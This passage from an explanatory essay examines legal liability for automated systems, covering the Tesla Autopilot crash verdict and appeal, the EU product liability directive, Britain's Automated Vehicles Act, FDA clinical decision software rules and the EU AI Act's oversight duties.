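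Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence more than supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. Benavides's estate and Angulo told that court that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

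Three state attorneys general also want the court to reverse the verdict or, if it doesn't, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

McGee is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone, because he could have prevented the crash by leaving the phone on the floor. Benavides and Angulo had no such choice, and warning McGee could not count as getting their consent. The verdict does not prove that the plaintiffs' design would have saved Benavides. Without Autopilot, McGee might have kept his eyes on the road, or he might have reached for the phone anyway.

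If the verdict stands, it gives carmakers a reason to make the car enforce the restrictions in its manual and to name their systems carefully. It could also make them offer less assistance, since a Model S with no Autopilot would have given the plaintiffs much less to sue over. The US Chamber of Commerce and its allies object that the verdict creates a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). That is a fair worry about cost, but if courts accepted standard practice as sufficient, a whole industry could keep using a warning where a safer design was available.

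### The EU's new liability rules

The new EU product liability directive, 2024/2853, will apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The first published text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products marketed before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) fixed this by changing the date to 8 December.

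Under the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Software, including AI, counts as a product.

Under Recital 31, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Makers must also expect some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Recitals guide courts but are not binding. The binding article requires courts to consider a product's labelling and instructions, among other circumstances, so a good warning can still count in the maker's favour.

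Under the directive, if the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must also take into account any failure to do so. A missed fire can therefore support a claim, while a false alarm that merely annoys someone cannot, so a maker worried about lawsuits has a reason to make its detector more sensitive. That could make people less safe if the extra false alarms led them to ignore the device. A claimant could still argue that an alarm people ignore has failed in its purpose.

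Under European law, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A driver therefore cannot win just by showing that another model brakes automatically, although it may help to show that the public has come to expect automatic brakes. If a product lacks a legally required safety feature meant to prevent the type of damage the claimant suffered, the court must presume a defect, though the maker can try to rebut that presumption.

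The biggest difference from *Benavides* is who pays. Under European law, when a defect and a third party's actions together cause the damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If a European court found a car defective after a similar crash, the people beside the SUV could claim all of their losses from the manufacturer, which might then recover part from the driver under national law. If the driver were injured, the court could reduce the driver's compensation because the driver was also at fault.

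This affects what a manufacturer has reason to build. In the earlier example, a $2 million sensor prevents accidents costing $5 million. A manufacturer that pays 33% of the losses saves $1.65 million by fitting the sensor, which is less than the sensor costs, while one that pays for all of them saves $5 million. Punitive damages can correct the American figure, but only if a jury finds unusually bad conduct. The European rule gives manufacturers a clearer incentive to protect bystanders than to protect careless users.

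Not every EU member state will be ready for the new Product Liability Directive. By September 2026, three had put it into national law and twelve had drafts, according to Baird (2026). Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, which has left the EU, the Law Commission is consulting on whether to treat software as a product, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

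### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of a car that is driving itself is generally not guilty of an offence arising from the way it drives. This protection applies only to cars that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves. A company, usually the manufacturer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", keeps other duties, such as having insurance.

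The car can end this protection by issuing a transition demand, a warning that the person must take control within a set period. The person stays protected until the period runs out or they take control. After that, they are responsible for the driving, even if they have not touched the wheel.

A demand that a person take over driving counts only if the person can perceive it and has enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, and it must also respond safely if the person never takes over.

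Suppose the period is ten seconds. If the car runs a red light eight seconds after the warning, the user-in-charge has committed no offence, but after 12 seconds they may have. Eriksson and Stanton found that some drivers need longer than that to take over. The length of the period therefore determines how many people become responsible before they are ready. Under the Act, it is settled when the government authorises each type of car.

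Participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues blamed the driver heavily, so the public might well decide such cases differently. The Act prevents a criminal court from blaming the driver in such cases during the transition period. When a self-driving car causes an accident, an earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever is liable.

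The Act encourages manufacturers of authorised cars to give early warnings and build a safe way of stopping. However, a manufacturer can avoid its duties by selling the system as driver assistance without seeking authorisation, which leaves the driver responsible throughout. Autopilot in 2019 needed constant supervision, so the Act would not have protected McGee. To limit such avoidance, the Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can safely drive itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

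### When a doctor makes the decision

Leaving the decision to a professional can also take a product out of regulation. In 2016 the US Congress excluded some clinical decision software from the legal definition of a medical device. The exclusion has four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets for the US Food and Drug Administration:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
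- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A warning that two drugs interact could meet all four conditions if it shows the doctor why. The Taiwanese AI that reads electrocardiograms would fail the first condition, even though a doctor decides what to do about its warning. A glucose alarm for people with diabetes would fail the third, because patients use it themselves.

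FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026, and its commissioner presented the change as a cut in unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that FDA kept many of its existing policies. But FDA now more clearly allows software to give a single recommendation instead of a list, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how FDA will judge whether a recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one.

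Software for urgent decisions is harder to classify. In its 2022 guidance, FDA treated such software as a device, because people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they have no time to consider anything else. FDA removed most of that language in 2026, but at least one passage still excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. The National Law Review suggests that this may be an oversight. In *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the law firm Katten still tells companies to expect regulation if their software issues time-critical directives.

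The FDA's earlier reasoning was sound, because a doctor who has to act within a minute may have formal authority but no time to review anything, much like Inagaki's pilot close to the decision speed.

The exemption encourages companies to show their software's reasoning and to offer options instead of commands, which could help a doctor spot an error. But the test is whether the doctor can review the advice, and Qazi and colleagues found that doctors who can may still review it poorly.

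The American trial of kidney alerts suggests that an alert may cause harm even when a doctor makes the final decision. Yet a company can sell exempt software without first showing the FDA how often its alerts are right or what happens to patients whose doctors see them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act follows the engineers' preference for safer design and also requires human oversight. Both provisions apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices.

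Article 9 sets an order for dealing with risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The provider, usually the developer, must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give information to the organisation using the system and, where appropriate, train that organisation's staff. A provider therefore cannot rely on a warning when it could feasibly have reduced the risk through design. The remaining risk only has to be acceptable, a term the article does not define.

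Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

The duties do not require a person to approve every decision. A system can act by itself and still comply if somebody can monitor it and step in. A hard stop that nobody in the organisation could override would be harder to justify, although the duties apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

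Knowing that a system can be wrong may not prevent automation bias, as Skitka's flight study showed. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how the Act divides responsibility between the provider and the organisation using the system. They conclude that its focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of it will be hard to enforce. A provider could formally comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, even if the employer gives each reviewer 20 seconds per case.

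The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately, with exceptions for some police and border work. Two reviewers who each independently caught half of the false matches would together catch three quarters of them, but they would catch fewer if the same misleading resemblance fooled both.

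None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duties will cover systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to help providers comply, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

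The Act's order also does not directly apply to most of the vehicles discussed so far. Cars, trains and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and only a few of the Act's articles cover them. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, though the Commission must add relevant AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

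Under the Act, as under FDA's exemption, a provider can benefit from leaving the decision to a person. Some systems that would otherwise be high-risk avoid that classification if they do not materially influence the decision, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessor. Whether a system influences a decision depends partly on how people respond to it. If an employer's recruiters nearly always interview the top five applicants in a system's ranking, the ranking largely determines who is interviewed, even if the employer describes it as preparatory.

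### Whether these rules reduce harm

The groups that have intervened in *Benavides* disagree about the effects of the verdict. A manufacturers' association argues that it would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both arguments are plausible, and both groups have an interest in the result.

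Research on liability gives the plaintiffs' lawyers limited support. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that market pressure and regulation already push makers of widely sold products towards safety, so the threat of lawsuits may do little to make those products safer. They found some support for this in studies of several such products. Their argument is weaker when the victims are bystanders, who did not choose the product and cannot punish its maker by buying from a competitor.

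The evidence is better for rules that require a particular device. British regulations of 1999, for example, made the railway install automatic braking, and risk then fell, although other improvements also contributed.

A regulator can also require more warnings. In December 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger reminders for Autopilot drivers to pay attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, because cars that had received it were still crashing.
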